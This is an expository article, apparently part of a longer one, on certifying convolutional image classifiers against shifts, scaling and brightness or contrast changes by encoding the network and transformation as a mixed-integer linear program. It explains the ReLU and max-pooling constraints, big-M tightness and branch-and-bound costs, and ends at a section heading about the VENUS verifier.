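# Local transformational robustness of image classifiers: certifying behaviour under shifts and colour changes with mixed-integer programs

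## Image classifiers, image transformations and mixed-integer programs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "the digit 7". The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example pictures rather than hand-written rules. A classifier used in a car should give the same label when the camera moves a little or the light changes. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) expresses this requirement as a mathematical property called local transformational robustness, which holds when the classifier gives one image the same label under every transformation in a stated range. The paper also shows how to decide whether a classifier has this property by rewriting the network and the transformation together as a mixed-integer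 linear program (MILP), a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write it as an array of size α × β × γ, meaning α by β pixels with γ colour values each (one for a grey picture, three for red, green and blue). They tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST picture has 28 × 28 pixels with one grey value per pixel, or 784 numbers in total.

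A convolutional network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer uses a kernel, a small grid of weights. The network lays the kernel over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It does the same for every other patch. A 15 × 15 kernel fits into a 28 × 28 picture at 14 positions in each direction (28 − 15 + 1), so it produces a 14 × 14 grid of sums. The network then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every sum, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Max-pooling shrinks the resulting grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block. With 2 × 2 blocks, the 14 × 14 grid becomes 7 × 7, and a block that holds 0, 3.1, 0.4 and 2 becomes 3.1.

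In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the preceding layer instead of just one patch. The last layer is fully connected and has one unit per class. Its weighted sums are the scores, and the class with the largest score is the label. If "7" scores 5.3, "9" scores 4.9 and every other digit scores less, the label is "7", with a margin of 0.4. The label changes when another class scores higher, so questions about robustness can be stated as questions about margins.

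Once training has fixed the weights, each weighted sum is a linear function of its inputs. ReLU is piecewise linear, since it returns 0 for negative x and x otherwise, and taking a maximum is also piecewise linear. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, points out that a network of weighted sums and ReLUs therefore acts as a linear function in some region around an input. Different regions have different linear functions, and a large network has an enormous number of regions.

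### Moving and recolouring a picture

An affine transformation moves the points of a plane in such a way that straight lines stay straight and ratios of distances along them do not change. To apply one, write the point (x, y) as the column (x, y, 1) and multiply it by a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (a₁₁, a₁₂, tₓ), (a₂₁, a₂₂, t_y) and (0, 0, 1). The new coordinates are

- x′ = a₁₁x + a₁₂y + tₓ
- y′ = a₂₁x + a₂₂y + t_y

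The extra 1 gives the constants tₓ and t_y a place in the matrix. Without them the point (0, 0) could never move.

A translation, or shift, has a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1 and a₁₂ = a₂₁ = 0, so it just adds tₓ and t_y to a point's coordinates. For example, tₓ = 3 and t_y = −2 send (4, 7) to (7, 5). A scaling has a₁₁ = a₂₂ = σ and zeros for a₁₂, a₂₁, tₓ and t_y, so σ = 2 sends (4, 7) to (8, 14). Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a scaling subsampling when σ is below 1 and zooming when σ is above 1. Other values of the a coefficients give rotations and shears, which their procedure does not cover.

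The matrix can move points to fractional positions, but an image has values only at whole-number positions. A shift of 3 pixels moves each pixel exactly onto another, but after a shift of half a pixel, software has to compute each value from neighbouring pixels. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This averaging causes much of the difficulty in later work.

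A photometric change keeps every pixel in place and changes its value from p to μp + ν. The factor μ sets the contrast and ν sets the brightness. With μ = 1.2 and ν = 10, pixel values of 50 and 100 become 70 and 130, so the gap between them grows from 50 to 60. A μ between 0 and 1 would shrink the gap, and changing ν alone would shift both values by the same amount. Because the same μ and ν apply to every pixel, all the photometric changes of an MNIST digit form a two-parameter family within the 784-dimensional space of possible images.

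### Testing some values and proving something about all of them

Suppose the question is whether a label survives every brightness change ν from 0 to 5. A tester might try ν = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Now take a network in which the margin of the correct class over its closest rival works out as

ReLU(ν − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − ν) − 0.2.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between ν and 2.5, so even a very small network can have such a margin. At the six tested values the margin is 2.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, so the classifier passes every test. But for ν between 2.3 and 2.7 the margin is negative and the rival scores higher. The value ν = 2.5 is a counterexample, meaning a parameter value in the range whose transformed image gets a different label.

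A finer grid of tests would have found this failure, but for any finite grid, some network fails in a small region between the grid points. Heuristic searches for counterexamples can find failures quickly, but they have the same weakness. Kouvaros and Lomuscio object to them because a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

To prove a lower bound on the margin, we treat ν as an unknown and consider two cases. If ν is at most 2.5, the margin equals 2.3 − ν. If ν is at least 2.5, it equals ν − 2.7. Both formulas are linear, so each takes its smallest value at an end of its interval. In both cases that value is −0.2, at ν = 2.5. If the network added 0.2 instead of subtracting it, the same two calculations would prove that the margin is at least 0.2 for all infinitely many values of ν. MILP solvers automate this kind of argument for problems with thousands of variables.

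### Linear programs and "either, or"

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which all the variables are real numbers. For example, finding the smallest value of 2.3 − ν with ν between 0 and 2.5 is a linear program with one variable. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

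Linear programs are easy in the sense that a computer can solve any of them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Mathematicians have known this since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. The size includes the number of bits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In November 2026 OpenAI removed that dependence with a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, one of the advances that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

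A linear program cannot express a choice between two alternatives. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does every point on the line between them, but an either-or choice must rule out the points in between. Binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, let us express such choices.

Take a firm that must send 20 kilos of goods with one of two couriers. Courier A charges 50 plus 1 per kilo, and courier B charges 20 plus 3 per kilo. Let a and b be the kilos that go with each, and let the binary variable z be 1 for courier A and 0 for courier B. The firm wants the smallest value of

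50z + a + 20(1 − z) + 3b

subject to these constraints, in which M is a large constant:

- a + b = 20, with a and b at least 0
- a ≤ Mz
- b ≤ M(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last constraint forces b to be 0, while a ≤ M has no effect as long as M is at least 20. If z = 0, a must be 0 and b ≤ M has no effect. In big-M constraints like these, the binary variable switches a constraint off by adding M to its right-hand side. Courier A costs 70 and courier B costs 80, so the solution is z = 1.

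*On disjunction convex hulls by lifting* (2024) calls big-M perhaps "the most powerful, feared, and abused modeling technique" in mixed-integer optimisation. The courier problem shows one reason to fear it. If M = 100 and z can be any number from 0 to 1, then z = 0.2 is enough to allow a = 20. The total is then 10 + 20 + 16 = 46, the price of one fifth of courier A and four fifths of courier B, a combination that isn't available. With M = 20, the same relaxation gives z = 1 and the true price of 70. Both values of M describe the same choice, but the solver has far less work to do with the smaller one.

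### Why a MILP can take exponential time

According to Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, all modern MILP solvers are based on branch-and-bound, an algorithm that goes back to Land and Doig. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. In the courier problem with M = 100, this gives an optimal value of 46 at z = 0.2. Since z must be 0 or 1, the solver then solves the problem once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, which gives optimal values of 80 and 70. In larger problems it keeps splitting, and it stops exploring a branch when the linear program there has no solution, has a solution that already meets the whole-number requirement, or cannot beat such a solution found elsewhere.

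With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, more than a billion for n = 30. Usually the solver can abandon most branches early. An integer program due to Jeroslow, one of the worst cases collected in *U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026), is an exception. The task is to find binary variables with 2(x₁ + … + xₙ) = n, where n is odd. No solution exists, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. But a solver that fixes one variable at a time has to go through at least 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 subproblems to establish this, which for n = 101 is more than two million billion. Until it has fixed more than (n − 1)/2 of the variables, it can always give the others fractional values that bring the sum to n/2, whichever values it has fixed, so it cannot abandon the branch.

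Splitting on the whole sum would end that search at once, because the sum would have to be either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and both are impossible. Most commercial solvers, however, branch on single variables. Dey and colleagues also constructed other problems, including a travelling-salesman instance, on which every branch-and-bound tree is exponentially large, whatever splits the solver uses.

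These theorems are about branch-and-bound, and less is known about all possible algorithms. MILP is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, and nobody has found such a method. NP-hardness alone does not prove that exponential time is necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete logic problem, needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow cautioned in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so the result changes nothing for someone running a MILP solver.

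Avoiding MILP would not help either, because deciding whether some valid input leads a network to a given kind of output is itself NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness even for networks with one layer.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an image and a range of transformations and tries to determine whether the label can change. It is sound if it never certifies a classifier that violates the property. The six brightness tests above would be an unsound verifier, because they would certify a network that fails at ν = 2.5. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each case is certified or violated. The two-case calculation is both sound and complete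 for its tiny network.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also applies "sound" and "complete" to the constraints that describe a network. Constraints are sound if they miss none of the network's behaviour and complete if they add none. The two usages are consistent, because if sound constraints have no solution, then no counterexample exists, and any solution to complete constraints is a real counterexample. *When to Trust AI* (2023) accordingly describes exact MILP encodings as both sound and complete.

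Exact encodings are hard to solve because they need many binary variables. A ReLU also involves an either-or choice, so each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative needs its own binary variable. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that even powerful commercial solvers generally fail to produce accurate bounds when there are hundreds of these variables. Many verifiers therefore use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all the transformed images and usually others too.

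The most common set of this sort is the pixel-noise ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a given radius. Two linear inequalities per pixel describe this box-shaped set, also called an L-infinity ball. For example, suppose a picture has only two pixels, with values 100 and 50, and its brightness can change by −10 to 10. The transformed pictures form a line segment from (90, 40) to (110, 60). The pixel-noise ball of radius 10 is the whole square with that segment as its diagonal, so it also contains (90, 60), which no brightness change can produce.

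Suppose a classifier labels a picture "edge" if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 40. A brightness change moves both pixels of (100, 50) together, so the difference stays at 50 and the label never changes. At (90, 60), the difference is only 30 and the label is different. That picture is a spurious counterexample, because it lies in the over-approximation but no transformation in the range produces it. A verifier that examines the whole square can be sound, because a label that holds on the square also holds on the segment. It is incomplete, because here it cannot certify the classifier even though no brightness change in the range alters the label. Reducing the contrast to μ = 0.7 gives (70, 35), where the difference is 35 and the label genuinely changes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to exclude violations unrelated to the transformation under study, so they put the transformation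 itself into the constraints.

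## The property: one label over a whole range of transformations

Local transformational robustness involves a classifier, one image, one transformation and a range of values for the transformation's parameters. In the notation of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a network CNN has the property for an image and a transformation T with range D if

CNN(T[d](image)) = CNN(image) for every d in D.

Here d is one choice of parameter values. For a shift it is a pair (tₓ, t_y), for a photometric change a pair (μ, ν), and for a scaling the single number σ. T[d] is the transformation with those values filled in, so T[d](image) is one altered image and CNN(T[d](image)) is its label. D is the transformation range, the set of all d for which the label must not change. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give a D with 7 × 7 = 49 members, so the property amounts to 49 equations. If μ can be any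 number from 0.9 to 1.1, there are infinitely many equations. Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that linear constraints can describe D, because D has to be encoded in a MILP.

A single counterexample breaks the property, however well the classifier does elsewhere. Studies of invariance often measure a weaker property. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied shifts, rotations, zooms and colour changes of increasing size to photographs and averaged the results over all images of a class. They found that two well-known networks were invariant up to a threshold that depended on the class and the transformation. But averages can hide failures on individual images. If each image fails at exactly one of 20 shifts, and the failures are spread evenly, accuracy is 95% at every shift even though no image is robust.

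A claim that a classifier is robust must also name D. A certificate for D covers every smaller range inside it, while a larger D adds equations that might fail. For one classifier in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the verifier certified 76 of 100 test images under shears of up to 0.1, but only 4 under shears of up to 0.2. It had 20 minutes per image, so some of the other 96 may be robust too. Ranges can also be in physical units. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes a classifier that shows pilots whether the runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

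Some verifiers instead look for the largest range of transformations over which the label stays the same. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for changes described by a text prompt. In one example, a picture of a samosa is made gradually more "round" until the model's label changes to "gyoza".

### A robust answer can be wrong

The right-hand side of the equation is the network's own label for the original image, which need not be the true one. A network that labels a certain 7 as "1", and still labels it "1" after every shift in the range, is robust for that image. A classifier that labels everything "1" is robust for every image, transformation and range. Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoided this problem by testing only images that the network had classified correctly. For such an image, robustness means that the network classifies every transformed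 version correctly, provided the transformation doesn't change the true label.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, make the same distinction for averages over many images. Their "correctness-preservation" requires that accuracy does not drop when the images change, and their "prediction-preservation" requires that the classifier keeps its answers. In one of their examples, the network ResNet50 classifies three photographs and six versions with altered brightness. It gets a third of each set right, so it passes the first requirement. But it keeps its answer on only five of the six altered versions, compared with all three of the least altered ones, so it fails the second.

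Comparing a network with itself requires no labelled images, so a verifier can check robustness on any picture a camera takes.

### One image or all images

The property is "local" because it concerns a single image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) had already defined a local and a global property in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. They call a model f "locally safe" for an input x if f(T(x; c)) passes a check P for every parameter value c, and "globally safe" if this holds for every x. P can be any test of the output, such as whether a self-driving car's steering angle stays within t of the original angle. For a classifier, Pei and colleagues require the top label of the transformed image to be among the top k labels of the original. With k = 1, this is exactly the property of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, so the main novelty of their 2018 paper is how they decide whether the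 property holds. Pei and colleagues run the classifier on every distinct image that the transformation can produce.

Global robustness, taken literally, is usually too strong a requirement. Suppose a classifier kept its label for every picture under a shift of one pixel to the right, with black filling the gap. After 28 such shifts, an MNIST digit becomes an entirely black picture. No shift changed the label, so the digit has the same label as the black picture. The same is true of every other digit, so the classifier gives everything one label. Repeated brightening leads to the same result if values above the maximum are clipped, because every picture eventually turns white.

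In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) state that no non-trivial classifier is globally robust to a non-trivial perturbation, and they attribute this to images close to a decision boundary. Their perturbations include clipping, and the claim has exceptions without it. For example, a classifier that uses only the differences between pixels keeps its label on every image under every unclipped brightness change.

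Their remedy is to require robustness only for images that the network classifies with a margin of at least δ, and to compute the smallest δ for which this holds. For one MNIST network, they considered all images labelled "2" and blackened a 3 × 3 square in the centre. Using mixed-integer programming, they found within three hours the exact margin above which this change can never turn the label into "3". The images include meaningless noise, since nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead adds an output with which the network can abstain. Two images that lie close together must then not get different ordinary labels, but one of them may get the abstention. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), there is still no agreed definition of global robustness.

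Kouvaros and Lomuscio credit the idea of checking image transformations to an earlier 2018 paper, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, which offers no method for checking them. The paper defines "semantic invariance" by dividing the possible inputs into equivalence classes and requiring the same output throughout each class. One of its examples is a car detector whose answer should not depend on the car's position or size in the picture.

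Equivalence classes don't suit a limited range such as "shifts of up to 3 pixels". If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C, but two shifts of 3 pixels can add up to a shift of 6. The class would therefore have to include every shift that can be reached by repeating shifts within the range. Local transformational robustness avoids this problem because it measures every shift from the same original image.

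Fixing the image also makes verification easier. The original's label is known in advance, so running the network on one transformed image is enough to expose a violation. Seshia and colleagues call semantic invariance a hyperproperty, meaning that a violation can only be detected by comparing two or more runs. A MILP for it would have to contain the network twice.

### Why not use a ball of pixel noise?

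Most verifiers in 2018 certified robustness to pixel noise by checking that the label stays the same for every image within a fixed distance of the original, a set called a ball. Kouvaros and Lomuscio argue that such balls cannot capture the robustness they want, and give two altered copies of an MNIST digit as an example. The brightened copy is at distance 17.16 from the original and the copy with random noise is at 16.02, so any ball centred on the original that includes the brightened digit also includes the noisy one. The brightened digit should clearly keep its label, but they think it is less clear that the noisy one should.

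The numbers are puzzling. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call them L-infinity distances but do not state the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no L-infinity distance can exceed 1. If they run from 0 to 255, both distances are below 7% of the scale, and noise that weak would hardly obscure a digit. The numbers may instead be Euclidean distances, which can reach 28 for an MNIST picture on the 0-to-1 scale. The argument depends only on the noisy copy being the closer one.

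As with the "edge" classifier earlier, certifying a ball that contains all the transformed images would still be enough to prove the property, but it can require far more than the property does.

If a classifier labels a two-pixel picture by the position of the brighter pixel, adding the same amount ν to both pixels never changes the label, provided values aren't clipped. For the picture (0.2, 0.6), the label stays the same even when values are clipped to the interval from 0 to 1, as long as ν is strictly between −0.6 and 0.8. A ball around this picture needs a radius of 0.25 to cover brightness changes of up to 0.25, but that ball also contains (0.45, 0.35), where the first pixel is brighter, so no sound verifier can certify it. The radius has to stay below 0.2, because at 0.2 the ball includes the tie (0.4, 0.4).

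For shifts, the ball can be useless. If a picture has a white pixel (1) next to a black one (0), shifting the picture one pixel along that line changes some pixel by 1. A ball that includes the shifted picture then has a radius of at least 1, so it contains every possible picture. Only a classifier that gives all pictures the same label could pass.

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measured the difference on real networks. They gave the same verifiers either the parameters of the transformation, such as a rotation angle, or an equivalent amount of pixel noise. With the parameters, the verifiers certified ranges around 100 to 1,000 times as large.

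Like Pei and colleagues, they point out that pixel noise is a transformation that gives each pixel its own parameter. A certificate for photometric changes is easier to get because it covers much less, and it does not guarantee robustness to noise.

### The true label has to survive

It is reasonable to demand the same label for every d in D only if the right answer stays the same throughout D. Local transformational robustness therefore makes sense for content-preserving changes, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish from indistinguishable ones in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In one of their examples, pirates streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to evade automatic detection, since viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Kouvaros and Lomuscio motivate their property by saying that a robust system gives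 the same label to images "that human perception finds indistinguishable", but "content-preserving" is a better term because people can easily tell a brightened digit from the original.

Suppose an upward shift cuts the top bar off a 7 and leaves a stroke that anyone would read as a 1. A good classifier should change its answer, but under the definition that change is a violation. Certifying the classifier over this range therefore proves that it misclassifies some of the images.

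A certificate for pixel noise can be valid even though the region it covers contains images whose true label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST model with a certificate for noise of radius 0.4. For 87% of the test images, the model provably gave every image within that radius the original's correct label. The researchers then altered digits within the radius so that people would read them as different digits. On the examples they made by hand, the model's label matched people's only 12% of the time.

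Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a general measure of distance that prevents this is as hard as the classification task itself. Such a measure would place all pictures with the same true label as x closer to x than any others, so anyone who had one could label a new picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The range therefore has to come from knowledge of the task. This can be simple for shifts, since a digit with four blank pixels on every side can move up to four pixels in any direction without being cut off. Tramèr and colleagues treat small shifts and rotations as known to preserve the label. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that a range of photometric changes should typically exclude the change that turns every pixel black, though some of their test ranges go too far in other ways, such as shrinking a digit elevenfold.

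To find the range for colour changes and other effects, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture showed a car. They looked for the point at which the answers got significantly worse. They expressed this point on a scale of visible change from 0 to 1 rather than in μ or ν, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. With artificial frost, people's accuracy held until the visible change reached 0.84 on ImageNet photographs, but only until 0.61 on CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures.

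These limits are averages over many pictures, while local transformational robustness is about a single picture. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the appropriate amount of robustness varies from input to input, and that even a tiny amount may be acceptable near the boundary between two labels. For example, a range that suits most pictures may be too wide for a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

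## The classifier and the question written as linear constraints

Kouvaros and Lomuscio write the search for a counterexample as a list of linear constraints, some with binary variables. Every solution contains the parameters of a transformed image that the classifier labels differently. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the classifier is robust.

### One network for the transformation and the classifier

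The procedure treats the transformations as extra layers placed before the classifier, so the combined network takes the original image as input. Training has already fixed the classifier's weights, which leaves only the transformations' parameters to choose. Each parameter becomes a variable that can take any value in its range. Each number the combined network computes also becomes a variable, and each layer adds constraints that tie its outputs to its inputs.

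The small brightness network from earlier is enough to show the whole construction. Its margin was ReLU(ν − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − ν) − 0.2, for ν from 0 to 5. As constraints, this becomes

- 0 ≤ ν ≤ 5
- x₁ = ν − 2.5 and x₂ = 2.5 − ν
- y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- y₁ + y₂ − 0.2 ≤ 0

The last line requires the rival class to score at least as high as the correct one. Setting ν = 2.5 and the other four variables to 0 satisfies every constraint, so ν = 2.5 is a counterexample. If the network added 0.2 instead of subtracting it, the last line would be y₁ + y₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0. That is impossible because the output of a ReLU is never negative, so the label would not change for any ν in the range.

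Only the third line is not yet linear. The weighted sums and convolutions are already linear equations. For each position of a 15 × 15 kernel on a greyscale image, the convolution gives one equation with 225 weights and a bias.

### Four constraints for a ReLU

For a unit with input x and output y = ReLU(x), Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a binary variable δ, a large constant M and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
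- y ≥ x
- y ≤ x + Mδ
- y ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ x. Together with the second, it forces y = x, and the first then requires x to be at least 0. The fourth only limits y to M. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second requires x to be at most 0. The third has no effect because M is large.

So δ is 1 when the unit is off, meaning it outputs 0. The 2018 paper describes δ as marking an output above 0, but its constraints give δ the opposite meaning. Later work by the same group uses 1 for "on". At x = 0, δ can take either value, and y is 0 in both cases.

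M must be large enough. Suppose x can reach 3 but M is only 2. For x = 2.5, δ = 0 would require both y = 2.5 and y ≤ 2, and δ = 1 would require x ≤ 0. The constraints then have no solution, even though the network can process this input. If every counterexample produces such a value of x, the verifier certifies a classifier that violates the property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which reimplements an earlier verifier that uses this kind of encoding, calls that verifier sound and complete only if the constant is large enough.

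### Why a needlessly large M is slow

As with the couriers, a needlessly large M makes more work for the solver. If a unit's input x lies between −2 and 3, the third constraint only needs a constant of 2, because x + 2 is never negative, and the fourth only needs 3. The last two constraints then become y ≤ x + 2δ and y ≤ 3(1 − δ).

Once the solver relaxes δ to any number from 0 to 1, the largest possible y for a given x is where the two limits are equal, at δ = (3 − x)/5. Substituting this δ gives

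y ≤ 1.2 + 0.6x.

With M = 100 in both places, the limits are equal at δ = (100 − x)/200, which gives y ≤ 50 + x/2. At x = 0, the true value of y is 0, while the relaxed bounds are 1.2 and 50.

| Constants in the two constraints | Relaxed bound on y | At x = 0 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.2 + 0.6x | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.5 + 0.5x | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 and 100 | 50 + 0.5x | 50 | 51.5 |

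The line 1.2 + 0.6x joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (−2, 0) and (3, 3), so no linear upper bound can be tighter over the whole interval.

Suppose a rival class can match the correct class's score only if y reaches 4, which is impossible because y is at most 3. With the tight constants, the relaxed program has no solution, so the solver finishes after one linear program. With M = 100, the relaxed program has solutions such as x = 3, y = 4 and δ = 0.01, so the solver has to split the problem into a case with δ = 0, where y = x ≤ 3, and a case with δ = 1, where y = 0. Neither case has a solution, so the solver reaches the same answer after three linear programs.

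A loose bound hardly matters when there is only one unit. In a real network, the next layer multiplies each loose bound by a weight and adds it to others. The relaxed scores can then be so far from the true ones that the solver cannot discard any branch until it has fixed most of the units.

Verifiers therefore compute bounds on every unit's input before building the program. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest value of each weighted sum from the ranges of its terms. This is fast but treats the terms as independent. In the brightness network, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2.5 and 2.5, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −5 and 5, although it is always 0. Symbolic interval analysis instead keeps the bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs, so ν − 2.5 and 2.5 − ν cancel.

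Good bounds also remove binary variables. If x lies between 0.5 and 3, the unit is always on and the equation y = x replaces all four constraints. If x lies between −3 and −0.5, the unit is always off and y = 0. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues call these units stable and all others unstable in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). They explain that the efficiency of branch-and-bound depends on how many units are unstable and how tight the bounds are.

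Since tighter bounds take longer to compute, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) proposes computing them progressively. The verifier runs the fast procedures first and uses slower ones only where a better bound could still improve the program. If a fast procedure shows that x can never be positive, the verifier stops tightening that unit's bounds, because the unit is off regardless of their exact values.

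### Max-pooling with fewer binary variables

Max-pooling outputs the largest number in a block. Earlier encodings used one binary variable for each number in the block, to mark which one is the largest. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead write the position of the largest number in binary, so they need only ⌈log₂ n⌉ binary variables for n numbers. For a 2 × 2 block with the numbers x₁ to x₄ and the output y, they use two binary variables, δ₁ and δ₂, and these constraints:

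- y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≥ x₃ and y ≥ x₄
- y ≤ x₁ + M(δ₁ + δ₂)
- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − δ₁ + δ₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + M(δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(1 − δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)

The bracket after each M counts the digits in which (δ₁, δ₂) differs from that position's code, which is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Exactly one bracket is therefore 0, and the other three constraints have no effect. If the block holds 0, 3.1, 0.4 and 2, then y must be at least 3.1. The choice (0, 0) would require y ≤ 0, (0, 1) would require y ≤ 0.4 and (1, 1) would require y ≤ 2. Only (1, 0) is possible, and it requires y ≤ 3.1, so y = 3.1.

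If n is not a power of 2, some codes do not belong to any position. A 3 × 3 block has nine numbers and needs four binary variables, which can form 16 codes, so seven are unused. For each unused code, an extra constraint requires the chosen code to differ from it in at least one digit.

Fewer binary variables don't guarantee a shorter search. If δ₁ and δ₂ can both be 0.5, every upper limit in the 2 × 2 example becomes xⱼ + M. With one binary variable per number, each at 0.25, the limits would be a little tighter, at xⱼ + 0.75M. As with a ReLU, good bounds help, because a number that can never be the largest in its block needs no code.

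### "Some other class scores at least as high"

The network's last step, picking the class with the largest score, needs no separate encoding because the program only needs constraints requiring some other class to score at least as high as the original label. The solver must choose that class, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode this choice the same way as for max-pooling.

Suppose the network labels the original image "7". Four binary variables spell out a rival digit, and for each digit j other than 7 the program contains the constraint

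s₇ ≤ sⱼ + M × (number of binary digits in which the chosen code differs from j),

where s₇ and sⱼ are the scores. Choosing the code 1001, for example, activates the constraint s₇ ≤ s₉ and switches off the other eight. Further constraints exclude the codes for 10 to 15, which no digit uses, and the code for 7 itself. If 7 were allowed, the solver could choose it to switch off all nine constraints and would then report a violation for every classifier.

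A tie counts as a violation, because the constraint is satisfied when s₇ and s₉ are equal. The inequality cannot be strict, because MILP solvers only accept constraints with ≤, ≥ or =. In the brightness network, if the constant were 0 instead of −0.2, the margin would be 0 at ν = 2.5 and positive everywhere else. If the network resolved ties in favour of the correct class, it would be robust by the definition, but the program would still have a solution.

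Together, these constraints form a program of moderate size for the MNIST network that Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested. The network's three 15 × 15 kernels produce 3 × 14 × 14 = 588 sums, each followed by a ReLU, and 2 × 2 pooling reduces them to 147 numbers. The ReLUs need up to 588 binary variables, the pooling needs 294 and the choice of a rival needs four, for a total of up to 886 before adding any for the transformation. Using one binary variable for each of the 588 numbers entering the pooling would have raised that maximum to 1,180.

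### Robust if and only if there is no solution

The complete program combines the constraints that fix the original image, those of every layer and those for a rival class. Its objective is the constant 0, since nothing needs to be maximised or minimised. Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper states that the classifier is locally transformationally robust for the image and the transformation if and only if this program has no solution. The proof shows how to turn a counterexample into a solution and vice versa.

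If the range contains a counterexample d, the program has a solution. The parameter variables take the values in d, and the other variables take the values the network computes on the transformed image. Each ReLU's binary variable is set by whether the unit is on or off, each pooling code by the position of the largest number, and the last code by the new label. These values satisfy all the constraints. So if the program has no solution, the range contains no counterexample, which makes the verifier sound.

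Suppose the program has a solution. Its parameter values determine the transformed image, because the transformation constraints allow only one result for each choice of parameters. The image determines the first layer's weighted sums, these determine the ReLU outputs, and so on up to the scores. The solution therefore contains exactly the scores that the real network would compute for that image, and the last constraints guarantee that another class scores at least as high. This makes the verifier complete and gives the user an actual misclassified image.

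The proof concludes here that the label has changed, but this does not follow if the scores are tied. The theorem is correct if ties count as violations. Otherwise, the verifier can reject a classifier that barely passes, but it never certifies one that fails.

Both directions of the proof assume that the constraints describe each transformation exactly. The solver could miss a counterexample if the constraints left out an image, or report a spurious one if they admitted an image that the transformation cannot produce. Kouvaros and Lomuscio simulate shifts by fractions of a pixel with a layer of pixel noise, which admits such extra images. The proof also assumes a sufficiently large M and exact arithmetic, but real solvers round numbers and accept small violations of constraints.

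### How VENUS shortens the search

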